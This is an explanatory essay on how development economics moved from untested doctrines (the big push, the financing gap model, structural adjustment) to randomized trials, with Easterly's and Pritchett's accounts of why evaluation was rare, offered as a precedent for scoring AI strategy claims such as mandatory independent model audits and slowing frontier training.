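# Randomized evaluation in development economics as a precedent for testing AI strategy

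## What is a policy doctrine, and what does it mean to score one?

Development economics studies why some countries are poor and what could make them richer. For much of its history, development economists advised on whole economies, such as how much to invest, which industries to build and when to cut public spending. From the mid-1990s, a growing number took up narrower questions and began using randomized controlled trials (RCTs, or simply trials). In a trial, researchers randomly choose which people, schools or villages receive a policy, then compare them with those that don't.

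An AI strategy question asks which large-scale course of action would make the arrival of advanced AI go better. One such question is whether to slow its development. Some people who work on AI strategy now look to development economics as a precedent, because economists in that field gave confident advice for decades before anyone checked much of it.

Many bodies make development policy. The governments of poor countries run the schools, clinics and tax offices. The World Bank lends them money for projects and reforms, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that are struggling to pay their foreign bills, usually on conditions. Donor agencies, the aid departments of richer governments, give grants and low-interest loans, and charities run their own schemes. Donor governments provided $174.3 billion in aid in 2025, about 0.26% of their combined national income, according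 to preliminary figures from the OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich countries. That was 23.1% less than in 2024 after inflation, the steepest annual fall on record. Germany and the United States gave about $29 billion each.

### A doctrine and a programme

A doctrine is a general belief about what causes good outcomes, together with the policies that follow from it. A programme is a single intervention, such as free textbooks or a small loan, that someone can give to some people and not to others. People can easily mistake one for the other, as with microcredit, the lending of very small sums to poor people without collateral.

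The best-known champion of microcredit is the Bangladeshi economist Muhammad Yunus, who began by lending $27 to free 42 villagers from moneylenders and went on to found Grameen Bank. When Yunus gave his *Nobel Prize lecture* in 2006, Grameen was lending to nearly seven million people, 97% of them women. He said that once the poor could use their energy and creativity, "poverty will disappear very quickly." The Norwegian Nobel Committee (2006) was more careful, writing that microcredit alone could not eliminate poverty but "must play a major part." Both statements rest on the doctrine that small loans lift people out of poverty. This doctrine doesn't specify a lender, an interest rate, a country or a number of years.

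The loan that one Indian lender, Spandana, sold in Hyderabad in the mid-2000s was a programme rather than a doctrine. *The miracle of microfinance?* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2014) describes its terms. Six to ten women aged 18 to 59 formed a group, and each was liable for the others' debts. The first loan was 10,000 rupees, about $200, which the borrower repaid over 50 weeks at an annual rate of 24%. Spandana offered no business training and did not ask what the money was for. It could open a branch in one neighbourhood and not in the next, and in 2005 the researchers picked 52 of 104 poor neighbourhoods at random to get one.

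A trial of Spandana's loan bears only indirectly on the doctrine. If the trial finds that the loan does nothing to reduce poverty, a believer can reply that a non-profit lender would have charged less, or that Grameen's version, which presses borrowers to change how their households live, would have done better. Banerjee and colleagues raise both possibilities, and both are reasonable. But if a believer can produce such a reply for every result, no result counts against the doctrine.

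### Scoring a claim

Scoring a claim means comparing what it predicted with what happened, using a rule that is fixed beforehand and allows the claim to score badly. "Small loans lift people out of poverty" is too vague to score because it leaves out how many people, how far, by when, and compared with what. A version that could be scored might be that two years after a lender opens a branch in a neighbourhood, average household spending there will be at least 5% higher than in similar neighbourhoods without one. If the difference turns out to be 1%, the claim scores badly, however its supporters explain the result.

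Spandana made one forecast specific enough to be proved wrong, which was that 80% of eligible households would borrow. Banerjee and colleagues surveyed the neighbourhoods 15 to 18 months after lending began and found that 26.4% of eligible households had a loan from any microlender.

That score was easy to work out, since anyone can count borrowers. It is harder to score a lender on reducing poverty. Yunus cited an internal Grameen survey in which 58% of borrowers had risen above the poverty line. Even if that count was exact, it doesn't show how many would have done so without a loan, and the number could be large. In the Hyderabad neighbourhoods where Spandana had not opened a branch, average monthly household spending rose from 4,888 rupees in 2005 to 7,662 in 2007, after inflation. (The comparison is rough, because the two surveys covered different households and about 18% of those in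 the later one had borrowed from other microlenders.) If a lender had been working in those neighbourhoods and compared its clients before and after, it could have credited its loans with a 57% rise that was mostly due to the city's economic boom. Early reports of microcredit's success often rested on such before-and-after comparisons, or on anecdotes, according to *Where Credit Is Due*, from J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty policies.

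### The outcome nobody sees

What the lender lacks in that story is the counterfactual: what would have happened to the same people without the policy. Statisticians write it down with potential outcomes. For each unit, which may be a person, a village or a country, there are two:

- Y(1), the outcome if the unit gets the policy;
- Y(0), the outcome if it does not.

The effect of a policy on a unit, such as a household, is Y(1) − Y(0), the unit's outcome with the policy minus its outcome without it. If a household would spend 7,000 rupees a month with a loan and 6,800 without one, the effect of the loan is 200 rupees. But we can observe only one of these amounts, because the household either takes the loan or does not. Holland called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986).

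Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to assume that things stay the same. A person who flicks a switch and sees the light come on concludes that the switch did it, assuming the room would otherwise have stayed dark. Laboratory scientists have made great progress this way, but the assumption can't be tested. A before-and-after comparison relies on the same assumption about an entire city, and in Hyderabad it would have been badly wrong.

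The other way is to give up on the individual unit and estimate an average. The average treatment effect is the mean difference in outcome that a programme causes across the people studied:

average treatment effect = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] = average Y(1) − average Y(0)

The rearrangement on the right-hand side makes it possible to estimate the effect, because the two averages can come from different people. People who got the programme provide information about Y(1), and people who didn't get it provide information about Y(0). How good the estimate is depends on how people ended up in one group or the other.

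### How a useless programme can look effective

In an invented village of 100 families, each with one child, a charity offers a free evening class that has no effect on any child's test score. Fifty families are keen on schooling, and their children score 70. The other fifty are less keen, and their children score 50. Families choose whether to join, and most of the keen ones do.

| | Keen families | Other families | Average score |
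|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the class | 40 | 10 | 66 |
| Stayed away | 10 | 40 | 54 |

The charity can truthfully report that children in its class score 12 points higher than the rest. The gap splits into two parts:

(average Y(1) of joiners − average Y(0) of joiners) + (average Y(0) of joiners − average Y(0) of the others)

The first bracket is the real effect of the class on those who joined it, 66 − 66 = 0. The second is selection bias, the error that arises when those who receive a policy already differed from those who did not. Here it is 66 − 54 = 12, the entire gap. If the charity had instead sought out struggling families, the bias might have made a helpful class look harmful.

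An analyst who knew which families were keen could compare keen families who signed up with equally keen families who didn't, and find that the program had no effect. But surveys seldom record keenness or the other reasons people sign up. Banerjee and colleagues point out that evaluations of microcredit faced this problem from two sources, because borrowers chose to borrow and lenders chose which villages to work in.

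If the charity instead draws 50 names from a hat, each group will on average have 25 keen families and 25 others. With that split, both groups average 60 and the gap is zero, which is the correct answer. A particular draw may be uneven; with 27 keen families in the class and 23 outside it, the gap is 1.6 points. But the draw is equally likely to favour either group, so the errors cancel over many possible draws, and they tend to shrink as the number of families grows. The lottery also balances the groups on traits that nobody has measured or thought of, which even careful matching cannot guarantee. This is what it means to say that random assignment removes selection bias "on average." The statistician R. A. Fisher proposed random assignment in 1925, but economists took much longer to try it in poor countries.

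Researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely outcomes are spread, to compare results from tests with different scales. In the village, the SD of scores is 10 points. A class that truly raised scores by 2 points would have an effect of 0.2 SD, and the spurious gap of 12 points is 1.2 SD.

A randomized trial in one village cannot establish whether its result holds in another. The extent to which a result holds in other places, times or organisations is called its external validity. The Hyderabad trial took place in a booming city with a for-profit lender, Spandana, and left out the neighbourhoods where Spandana most wanted to work. Any of these facts could limit how well its result applies elsewhere. Repeating the experiment in other places partly addresses the problem, and other teams ran microcredit trials in Morocco, Bosnia-Herzegovina, Mexico, Mongolia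 and Ethiopia. To combine results without favouring some studies over others, researchers can conduct a systematic review, in which they search for all the studies on a question by stated rules and summarise what the studies jointly show. Many reviews include a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the separate estimates.

### Three doctrines about AI

The same vocabulary fits claims about AI strategy, though it fits some better than others. One such claim is that mandatory independent testing of AI models before release lowers serious harm. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the state laws in force or on the way in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Some lawmakers want more, and the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require the largest AI companies to submit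 their models to independent audits. OpenAI supports parts of the bill, according to CBS News in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The Massachusetts Senate passed a testing requirement in July 2026, but the House version of the bill lacks it. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the two chambers were still negotiating in December.

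There are decent reasons both to expect outside testing to help and to doubt it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessors may have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own staff and bring a wider range of expertise, but that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Comparing companies that already invite outside testers with those that don't would not settle the matter, because careful companies may be the most likely to volunteer, and their models might cause less harm even if the tests were worthless.

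A second claim is that slowing frontier training, the training of the most capable new models, lowers total risk. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 for tools to slow AI if that became necessary. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace in September, within nine hours of one another. PBS News found in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) that Washington was in no hurry to act on the warnings. Supporters of slowing hope it would buy time for safety research and for governments to prepare. Opponents fear that less careful developers would catch up in the meantime. Both effects could occur, and the claim is about their net effect on risk. Because the claim is also about the whole world, we can observe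 only one of Y(1) and Y(0), with no other world to use as a comparison.

The third claim, which worries funders, is that funding safety research also speeds up AI capabilities, meaning what the systems can do. Research into why models make mistakes may make them safer, but a model that makes fewer mistakes is also a better product. How much a grant speeds things up depends on what companies would have discovered without it, which is a Y(0) that no funder observes. This doctrine does at least include a programme that could be randomized, because grants go to some teams and not others. A funder with more good applicants than money could choose among them by lottery, which could show how a grant affects the winners' own output. Its effect on the pace of the entire field would be much harder to see.

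Economists who advised poor countries between the 1940s and the 1990s were in a similar position. Some urged a "big push" of investment across many industries at once. Later the World Bank and the IMF promoted structural adjustment, lending on condition of market-oriented reforms. The advisers were often able people, and a good deal of money followed their advice, but results took years to arrive and there was no matching country that hadn't followed the advice to compare against. Randomized trials then spread quickly. The five leading economics journals published none on development in 2000 and ten in 2015, according to *The Influence of Randomized Controlled Trials on Development Economics Research* (Banerjee, Duflo and Kremer, 2016). Researchers affiliated with J-PAL have now run more than 1,100 in over 90 countries, according to its *Introduction to randomized evaluations*. Nearly all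 the trials that made the method well known tested programmes. Doctrines about whole economies mostly went untested by trials, though they most resemble the question of whether to slow AI down.

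## What did the big push and structural adjustment claim, and how did they fare against the data?

The idea of the big push goes back to *Problems of Industrialisation of Eastern and South-Eastern Europe* (Rosenstein-Rodan, 1943), which estimated that 20 to 25 million of the region's 100 to 110 million people had little or no useful work on the land. Rosenstein-Rodan wanted industry to employ them, but he didn't expect private investors to build enough factories. A factory that would lose money on its own might make a profit if many others opened at the same time, but no single investor could arrange that.

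His example was a large shoe factory that hires 20,000 of these people. They would spend only a small part of their wages on shoes, so the factory would have to find the rest of its customers in a market that hasn't grown. If a million people instead took jobs across industries that together make most of what workers buy, their spending would provide most of the demand for the new industries' goods. Each industry would then run less risk of making goods it can't sell.

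Some of the benefits of a new business go to other firms. An employer who pays to train peasants for industrial work may lose them to a competitor because, as Rosenstein-Rodan put it, "There are no mortgages on workers." A power station may earn too little to attract investors, even if it makes producing electrical equipment worthwhile for another firm. He concluded that one body should plan all the region's new industry "like one huge firm or trust", so that a gain one factory couldn't collect would add to the profits of another with the same owner. Creditor countries would hold half the shares and the region the other half.

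He estimated that over ten years the region would have to find £3,600 million of its own money for industry and farming, when its yearly income was about £2,000 million. Even if people saved an average of 12% of a steadily rising income, which he thought was about the limit, they would save only £3,000 million. So he expected the programme to employ at most 70 to 80% of the surplus workers, and some of the rest would still have to emigrate.

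Those forecasts were specific enough to score, but nobody set up the trust, and after the war communist governments industrialised much of the region in their own way. The theory outlived the plan. According to Alacevich (2019), the big push and the related idea of "balanced growth" soon became the orthodoxy of postwar development economics. In its general form the doctrine is much harder to score, because it doesn't specify how big a push has to be. If a country invests heavily and stays poor, a believer can answer that it should have invested more, or in more industries at once. (Later projects tried the idea on single villages, which at least have other villages nearby for comparison.)

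### The financing gap

Lenders needed a figure for each country, and by the 1970s they had a simple way to calculate one. Easterly (1999), in *The Ghost of Financing Gap*, traced the method to two growth theorists, Roy Harrod in 1939 and Evsey Domar in 1946. Domar's article was about recessions in the United States and did not discuss poor countries. He assumed unemployment was high enough to supply workers for any extra machines, which makes the growth rate of output proportional to the share of national income invested. In 1954 Arthur Lewis gave a reason to apply the same rule to poor countries, which seemed to have plenty of spare labour in the countryside.

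In 1966, Hollis Chenery and Alan Strout added aid to the growth model, where it would cover the difference between what a country needed to invest and what it could save. Chenery later became chief economic adviser to Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, and in 1971 economists there put his version of the model on a computer.

The key number is the incremental capital-output ratio, or ICOR. It is the share of GDP (the value of everything a country produces in a year) that a country must invest for each percentage point of growth. Lenders commonly used values between 2 and 5. For a country with a ratio of 3.5, a growth target of 7% and saving of 10% of GDP, the calculation is:

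investment needed = 3.5 × 7% = 24.5% of GDP

financing gap = 24.5% − 10% = 14.5% of GDP

Private money from abroad might cover part of the gap, and aid would fill the rest. But a country that saves less has a larger gap and so a claim to more aid, which gives its government a reason not to save.

Academic economists had largely dropped the model by the 1990s, but over 90% of the World Bank's country economists still used some variant of it, according to a survey Easterly cites. Easterly worked at the Bank and had helped to extend its version a few years earlier. In 1996 Bank economists assumed an ICOR of 3 and a growth target of 7% for Uganda, and told donors that cutting aid could harm growth over the next few years. The IMF taught officials from poor countries to multiply target growth by the ICOR. Donors also made political and other judgements, so the model influenced aid budgets but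 did not determine them. Easterly suspected that it lasted partly because no other method produced a figure so easily.

### How the model scored

The model gives two predictions that anyone can check against national accounts data. Each dollar of aid should raise investment by at least a dollar, and higher investment should raise growth by a fixed proportion within about a year.

To check the first claim, Easterly estimated separately for each of 88 countries that received aid between 1965 and 1995 how investment moved with aid. Only six countries showed a statistically significant relationship (one unlikely to come from chance alone) in which investment rose at least one for one with aid. Two of the six, Hong Kong and China, received almost no aid. The others were Tunisia, Morocco, Malta and Sri Lanka. In 53 countries, investment tended to be lower when aid was higher.

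The pass mark is somewhat strict. Even if the true figure were exactly one everywhere, about half the estimates would fall below one by chance, so a correct model would fail in around 44 countries. But the model failed in 82, and chance can't explain why the relationship was negative and statistically significant in 36.

Easterly tested the second prediction on 138 countries, using data from between 1950 and 1992. A country passed if growth rose significantly with the previous year's investment, if the implied ICOR was between 2 and 5, and if growth was roughly proportional to investment, as the formula requires. Four passed: Israel, Liberia, Tunisia and the French territory of Réunion. Tunisia was therefore the only country to pass both tests, and Easterly notes that one success out of 138 could easily have occurred by chance.

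Defenders of the model could still argue that investment is necessary for growth, even if it isn't sufficient. If 7% growth needs investment of 24.5% of GDP, then years of 7% growth should nearly always follow years with at least that much investment. Easterly found that only 9% did. A single year is a demanding test, since a good harvest can raise growth without new investment, but the share was still only 11% over four-year periods.

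He then worked out how rich each country would have become if the model had been right, using this formula:

growth per person = (initial investment + rise in aid) ÷ 3.5 − population growth

A country that began by investing 14% of GDP and later received an extra 7% of GDP in aid would grow by 21 ÷ 3.5 = 6% a year, or 3% per person if its population grew by 3%. On this calculation Zambia, which started with high investment and later received a lot of aid, would have been an industrialised country by the 1990s. In fact it was one of the poorest in the world, and its investment had fallen as aid increased.

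The model did badly across aid recipients as a whole, though its error in a typical country was smaller than in Zambia, one of its worst misses. It predicted rapid growth for Chad, Guyana and Mozambique, which did terribly, and failed to predict the rise of Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The correlation between predicted and actual growth from 1961 to 1992 was slightly negative.

Easterly acknowledges that his tests cover only the short run, and that other researchers have generally found that investment and growth go together over long periods. The tests also do not measure the effect of aid, because donors did not give it out at random. A drought can reduce investment and bring in aid in the same year, so the two move in opposite directions even if the aid does a lot of good. This would be a serious flaw in a verdict on aid, but it is much less of a problem here because lenders used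 the model to make forecasts, and we can compare a forecast with the outcome without knowing the counterfactual.

### Lending in return for reform

During the 1980s many economists came to think how a country used its money mattered more than how much it invested. They pointed to countries that had invested heavily and failed to grow, and blamed distorted prices. Lenders kept the financing gap model. They argued that aid would pay for the necessary investment, and that the conditions on their loans would lead governments to adopt the right policies.

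The World Bank's board approved the first programme of structural adjustment loans in February 1980, after the oil price shock of 1979. A government would receive money over several years and in return would reform its trade rules and prices. The Bank expected this to take three to five years per country. *What did structural adjustment adjust?* (Easterly, 2004) describes a 1981 loan to Côte d'Ivoire, the first of 26 adjustment loans to that country. In return, the government was to raise public savings, restructure state companies and let world market conditions guide investment.

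The IMF made similar loans, and the Bank often required a country to have one before it would lend. The IMF's loans put more weight on cutting budget deficits, bringing down inflation and devaluing the currency. Both institutions promised that borrowers could balance their foreign payments and keep growing, which the Bank's president called "adjustment with growth" in 1986.

The best-known summary of this kind of advice is the Washington Consensus, a phrase that the economist John Williamson coined for the reforms that he thought most of official Washington wanted in Latin America in 1989. Williamson (2000), in *What Should the World Bank Think about the Washington Consensus?*, restates the ten points:

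- keep budget deficits under control;
- move public spending towards areas such as primary health care, primary education and infrastructure;
- lower marginal tax rates and tax a broader range of income and activity;
- let markets set interest rates;
- keep the exchange rate competitive;
- reduce barriers to trade;
- admit foreign direct investment;
- privatise state companies;
- remove rules that stop firms from entering or leaving a market;
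- secure property rights.

By 2000 most people were using the phrase to mean something more extreme, the belief that markets can handle everything. Williamson objected that he had never held that view. His list left out complete freedom for money to move across borders, for instance, because he didn't believe Washington agreed on it. He feared it could cause a financial crisis, and suspected that others in Washington did too. He also conceded that some of the fastest-growing East Asian countries had broken several of the rules on his list, including those on trade and deregulation.

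The confusion over the name makes the Washington Consensus hard to evaluate. When a privatisation goes wrong, as Williamson thought Russia's had, critics can reasonably count it against the doctrine, and supporters can reasonably reply that the original list meant privatisation with competitive bidding. Adjustment loans are easier to study because the lenders recorded who received them and when.

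### Thirty loans to Argentina

A simple comparison of borrowers with other countries would suffer from selection bias, because countries took adjustment loans when their economies were already in trouble. Easterly compares them to hospital patients, who are sicker than the average person in the street, though that doesn't mean hospitals make people sick. Researchers who tried to correct for this bias reached very different answers. In 1992 the World Bank credited adjustment lending with 4 extra percentage points of annual growth in middle-income countries and 2 in low-income ones. Two later studies found that IMF lending reduced growth.

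Easterly examined how often the same countries came back for more loans, which these studies had mostly ignored. The 20 countries with the most adjustment loans from the World Bank and the IMF averaged 19 each between 1980 and 1999. Some of them are listed below, with their growth from the first loan to 1999.

| | Adjustment loans, 1980–99 | Annual growth per person |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 30 | 1.0% |
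| Ghana | 26 | 1.2% |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 26 | −1.4% |
| Pakistan | 20 | 2.7% |
| Uganda | 20 | 2.3% |
| Mexico | 20 | 0.4% |
| Zambia | 18 | −2.1% |
| Average of the top 20 | 19 | 0.1% |
| Average of all developing countries | 7 | 0.3% |

When a country keeps receiving adjustment loans, the most likely explanation is that the loans aren't working. Easterly considers two others. The country may need several loans, but in that case its economy should improve as it receives more of them. Or its government may have accepted the money and skipped the reforms. That could well be true, but then it is hard to see why the lenders kept lending.

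To see whether countries improved with each additional loan, Easterly counted those with at least one severe imbalance, such as inflation above 40% or a heavily overvalued currency. About half the borrowers had such an imbalance, regardless of how many loans they had received. These problems became less common across the developing world by 1999, but countries with ten loans had improved no more than countries with few or none.

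He also compared the results with the lenders' expectations. In 1983 the World Bank's central projection was that income per person in developing countries would grow by 3.3% a year from 1982 to 1995. None of the 20 heaviest borrowers grew that fast over the period of their loans. This is strong evidence against the forecast but weaker evidence against adjustment lending, because the average developing country also fell far short of 3.3%. Whatever caused the poor growth also affected countries with few loans.

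Easterly accepts that the heavy borrowers might have done even worse without the loans. He calculates that if the World Bank's 1992 estimate were right, Mexico's income per person would have shrunk by 3.6% a year without adjustment lending, enough to halve it in about 19 years. Zambia's income per person, which shrank by 2.1% a year with the loans, would have shrunk even faster. These outcomes are possible, but anyone who believes the loans helped a great deal has to believe that outcomes like these would have happened without them.

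Of the 18 low-income countries that took the most adjustment loans, 17 later qualified for an international debt relief scheme for poor countries with unmanageable debts. Only 8 of the 17 low-income countries that took fewer loans did. The hospital problem applies here too, since the heavy borrowers may have been in worse shape from the start.

Finally, Easterly tried to isolate the effect of the loans on growth with an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how many loans a country gets but doesn't otherwise affect its growth. He used signs that a country mattered to powerful governments, including its population, its colonial history, its votes at the United Nations and its military aid from the United States. Such countries could get loans for reasons unrelated to their economies. Zaire, for example, received nine under the dictator Mobutu despite its abysmal policy record.

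The estimated effect on growth was positive but tiny and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Easterly (2002), a working-paper version of the same study, also found no growth effect, "positive or negative". It reported small improvements in some economic policies, but the 2004 version reports none.

The loans may still have had an effect. The instruments explained only about 27% of the variation in how many loans countries received, so the method could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. Easterly's evidence is much stronger against the claim that adjustment lending reliably produced growth than against the claim that it helped somewhat. He revisited the Washington Consensus reforms in a 2019 paper, according to BBN Times.

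### Does aid make countries grow?

Other economists took on the broader question of whether aid of any kind raises growth. They mostly used regressions, a statistical method that estimates how growth varies with aid while holding other measured differences between countries constant. The most influential was the work of Burnside and Dollar (2000), in *Aid, Policies, and Growth*, who concluded that aid raises growth in countries with good policies and does little in countries with bad ones. In simplified form, their equation was:

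growth = a + b × aid + c × policy + d × (aid × policy) + other factors

If d is positive, aid does more for growth where policy is better. Burnside and Dollar measured policy with an index of inflation, the government's budget balance and openness to trade, and divided the years from 1970 to 1993 into four-year periods. *The Anarchy of Numbers* (Roodman 2004) reproduced their preferred result, with a value of 0.19 for d and almost zero for b. For each extra point on the policy index, aid worth 1% of GDP was associated with an additional 0.19 percentage points of growth a year. This suggested that donors should give more to countries with good policies.

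The result was fragile. In Burnside and Dollar's data, d was statistically significant only when they left out five unusual observations or added a further term to the equation. In *New data, new doubts*, Easterly, Levine and Roodman (2004) filled in missing figures, extended the data to 1997 and found that the result no longer held. In a follow-up also called *Aid, Policies, and Growth*, Burnside and Dollar (2004) used a new dataset for the 1990s and again concluded that the effect of aid depends on the quality of institutions and policies.

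By then, rival studies had reported that aid works everywhere but with diminishing returns, that it works best in countries facing economic shocks, that it works especially well a few years after a civil war if policies are good, and that it works outside the tropics but not in them. Roodman compared seven of these studies and found that between them they used two period lengths, three definitions of aid, three definitions of good policy and four sets of control variables. Those choices alone allow 72 versions of the same regression, and there was often no strong reason to prefer one to another. A researcher who tries enough of them will probably find a striking result, even without meaning to mislead.

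Roodman devised 19 tests and ran 86 checks in all. Most of the tests changed one such choice at a time or altered the sample. The link between aid and good policy did worst. Replacing Burnside and Dollar's policy index with the World Bank's own ratings of countries reduced d to zero. So did removing seven more of the 270 observations, which came from Botswana, Gabon, Mali and Zambia. Botswana had good policies, a lot of aid and fast growth in the 1980s, while Zambia had bad policies and poor growth. These two countries seem to have produced most of the pattern. Botswana's record is also ambiguous, because its growth may have attracted the aid.

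Some results survived Roodman's tests, such as slower growth in sub-Saharan Africa and faster growth in countries with better institutions, which is evidence against the objection that any regression will break if tested enough. Of the findings about aid, the one about the tropics held up best, but it isn't much use to a donor because most of the observations behind it came from countries entirely within the tropics.

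In *Counting Chickens When They Hatch* (2004, revised 2011), Clemens, Radelet and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to timing. A new road may raise output fairly soon, a vaccination campaign may take decades, and famine relief may never raise it, yet the best-known studies compared all aid with growth in the same few years. They also criticise these studies' instrumental variables, which relied heavily on a country's population. Population can affect growth in other ways, such as through trade, so it is not a valid instrument. The same objection applies to Easterly's study of adjustment loans, where population was one of only four instruments with a significant effect.

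When they reran three of the most influential studies without these instruments, and allowed time for aid to work, the results were similar across all three. An increase in aid of 1% of GDP typically came before a rise in investment of 0.3 to 0.5% of GDP and a rise in annual growth of 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. With an ICOR of 3.5, the financing gap model would have predicted rises of 1% of GDP in investment and about 0.29 percentage points in growth. On these estimates, the lenders were right that aid tends to help, but they expected roughly one and a half to three times as much growth as it brought, and expected it too soon. The effect also varied greatly between countries, was negative in some, and shrank as aid increased.

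Clemens and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that aid causes some growth, but they acknowledge that their method can't establish this the way a randomized experiment would. They compared each country with itself at an earlier date, which removes the influence of anything fixed, such as its climate or colonial past, but not of things that change. For instance, if donors tend to increase aid when a reforming government takes office, growth will follow the aid even if the reforms alone caused it.

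## Why were these doctrines so rarely tested?

Easterly needed only national accounts data and standard statistics to test the financing gap model. As far as he knew, nobody had fully tested it before, although lenders had used it for decades. Because most advocates of aid relied on the model, Easterly described the $1 trillion in aid given between 1960 and 1994 as one of the largest policy experiments ever based on an economic model.

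Part of the explanation is bad timing. While academic economists still took the model seriously, they lacked data on enough countries to test it. By the time they had the data, most had lost interest. But that doesn't explain why the lenders, who went on using the model, neither checked nor replaced it.

### Four reasons a bad formula lasted

Easterly offers four reasons, which he presents as speculation. The first is that the formula was convenient, and it also let an agency say that the aid it had calculated was necessary for growth.

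An economist accused of using an outdated model could also answer that everyone else used it too. Easterly compares this to crime, where any one offender is unlikely to be punished if almost everyone breaks the law. Instead, the few who departed from the model felt they had to explain themselves. A 1996 World Bank report on Russia, for example, warned readers that its projections did not come from an estimate of how much investment the country needed.

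His third reason is that a better model would be a public good, meaning that everyone could use it once someone had built it. Suppose it would take one economist a year to build and would improve a hundred country reports. It might be well worth building, but that economist would spend the whole year on it and see the benefit in only one report.

Easterly's fourth reason concerns academics, who might have tested the doctrines instead. Journals tend to reward new models at the frontier of the subject, and a paper showing that practitioners are misusing a model from the 1940s does much less for an academic's career.

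Easterly has little direct evidence for any of this apart from the apologetic note about Russia. Still, his account shows how a false belief can last without anyone hiding anything. Each economist may know that the model is poor and still have good reasons to use it one more time. Easterly proposed that lenders submit their models to outside academic review.

### When ignorance pays

In *It pays to be ignorant*, Pritchett (2002) argued that a programme's advocates have a reason not to measure its effect. They need political support for its budget, and a credible estimate may weaken that support.

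In a simplified example with invented numbers, some undecided funders will pay for a programme if they expect an effect of at least 5 on whatever scale they care about. The programme has an effect of either 12 or 0, and a free test would reveal which.

| | 50% chance of working | 30% chance of working |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effect | 6 | 3.6 |
| Chance of funding without a test | 100% | 0% |
| Chance of funding with a test | 50% | 30% |

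If the programme has a 50% chance of working, the funders expect an effect of 0.5 × 12 = 6 and pay without a test. A test can only hurt the advocate, because there is a 50% chance it would show that the programme does nothing. If the programme's chance of working is 30%, the expected effect is 3.6 and the funders refuse to pay. The advocate then has nothing to lose from a test and a 30% chance of getting the money.

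The switch comes at 5 ÷ 12, or about 42%. Above that point the advocate prefers not to test the programme, even if it will probably work. An advocate who is 90% sure of success still does better with guaranteed funding than with a 90% chance of it. So if a popular programme has never had a rigorous test, that isn't much evidence that its supporters privately think it fails.

Exaggeration makes the problem worse. If an advocate has persuaded funders that the chance of success is 50% but privately believes it is 10%, the advocate would expect a test to cut the chance of funding from 100% to 10%.

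The model therefore predicts that people will ask for evaluation when they are trying to win over sceptical funders, or when they oppose a programme that is already funded. People who run a secure and popular programme will tend to avoid evaluation.

The funders' interests differ from the advocate's. Suppose they set the bar at 5 because the same money would do that much good elsewhere. If they pay for the 50% programme untested, they gain 6 − 5 = 1 on average. If they wait for the test and pay only when it succeeds, they gain 12 − 5 = 7 half the time, or 3.5 on average. They should therefore insist on a test in the same case where the advocate wants to avoid one, and the model is incomplete without a reason why they don't.

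In Pritchett's account, as Duflo and Kremer (2003) summarize it, advocates mislead swing voters into believing exaggerated estimates. Duflo and Kremer suggest a complementary explanation in which nobody is systematically fooled. Policymakers know that advocates pick the most flattering studies but can't easily tell good studies from bad ones, so they discount them all. When an advocate presents a study showing a 100% rate of return, policymakers might assume the true figure is 10%.

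This discounting penalizes honest evaluators. If a trial finds an excellent return of 25%, a policymaker who applies the same tenfold discount will read it as 2.5%. A rival programme that claims 100% on the basis of a weaker study then looks four times as good. Advocates therefore have little reason to pay for a trial, even when their programme works.

The two accounts call for different remedies. If advocates are avoiding the truth, funders can make testing a condition of funding. If funders can't recognise good evidence, they need someone they trust to identify it for them. Duflo and Kremer proposed a specialist unit within international agencies that would pay for evaluations, check their quality and publish every result in a database, including the unfavourable ones.

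### The evaluation gap

In 2004 the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, set up a group to find out why good evaluations of social programmes were so rare. Its members included Duflo and several officials from development agencies, and it consulted more than 100 people. It published its findings in *When Will We Ever Learn* (Savedoff, Levine and Birdsall, 2006).

One of its main examples was community health insurance, which governments and agencies had promoted for decades as a way to pay for care in poor areas. The International Labour Organization had reviewed 127 studies covering 258 such schemes. Only two of the studies could support robust conclusions about whether the schemes gave people more access to health services. Many of the others had no control group or no data from before the scheme began.

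A 1995 review of reports by UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, found that 44 of 456 were impact evaluations, and that many evaluations used methods too weak to measure impact. More recent figures from the Inter-American Development Bank were no better. Of the bank's 593 active projects in July 2004, 97 reported collecting data on the people they served, and only 18 had data on a comparison group.

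Even famous successes were hard to verify. When another group at the Center asked leading experts to nominate major successes in public health, they named 56. The group excluded 12 as too new or too small, and another 27 because it could not document any impact.

These counts show that good evidence was scarce, but not how much was needed. Savedoff and colleagues wanted agencies to concentrate impact evaluations on new or expanding programmes whose effects were unknown, and did not think every programme needed one.

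Agencies sometimes spent heavily on data and still learned little. Duflo and Kremer describe India's District Primary Education Program, the largest education programme sponsored by the World Bank. Officials chose districts with low female literacy, and at first favoured those likely to show success quickly. Comparing test results in these districts with results elsewhere would probably make the programme look too weak, while comparing rates of improvement would make it look too strong. The programme also collected data only in the districts that took part. According to Savedoff and colleagues, the data collection cost millions of dollars, and a study with randomly chosen districts might have cost less.

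They begin their explanation of the gap with the same public good problem that Easterly described. An evaluation in one country can help governments in many others, but the agency that pays for it counts only its own benefit. Timing makes this worse, because evaluators usually have to start work before a programme does, when its managers are busy getting it running and won't see any results for years. Four or five years later, the same managers may be designing another programme and wishing they had evidence from the last one. A bad result can also make it harder to raise money, and some organisations have pressed researchers to soften unfavourable findings or have suppressed them.

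Ruth Levine, one of the group's leaders, added in *Boston Review* that aid agencies reward staff for getting programmes running rather than for learning from them. Managers often take money from evaluation budgets to pay for the programme itself. Levine and Savedoff wrote in the Center for Global Development's *Rescuing the World Bank* (2006) that the Bank recorded lessons about running projects but seldom produced knowledge about which projects worked.

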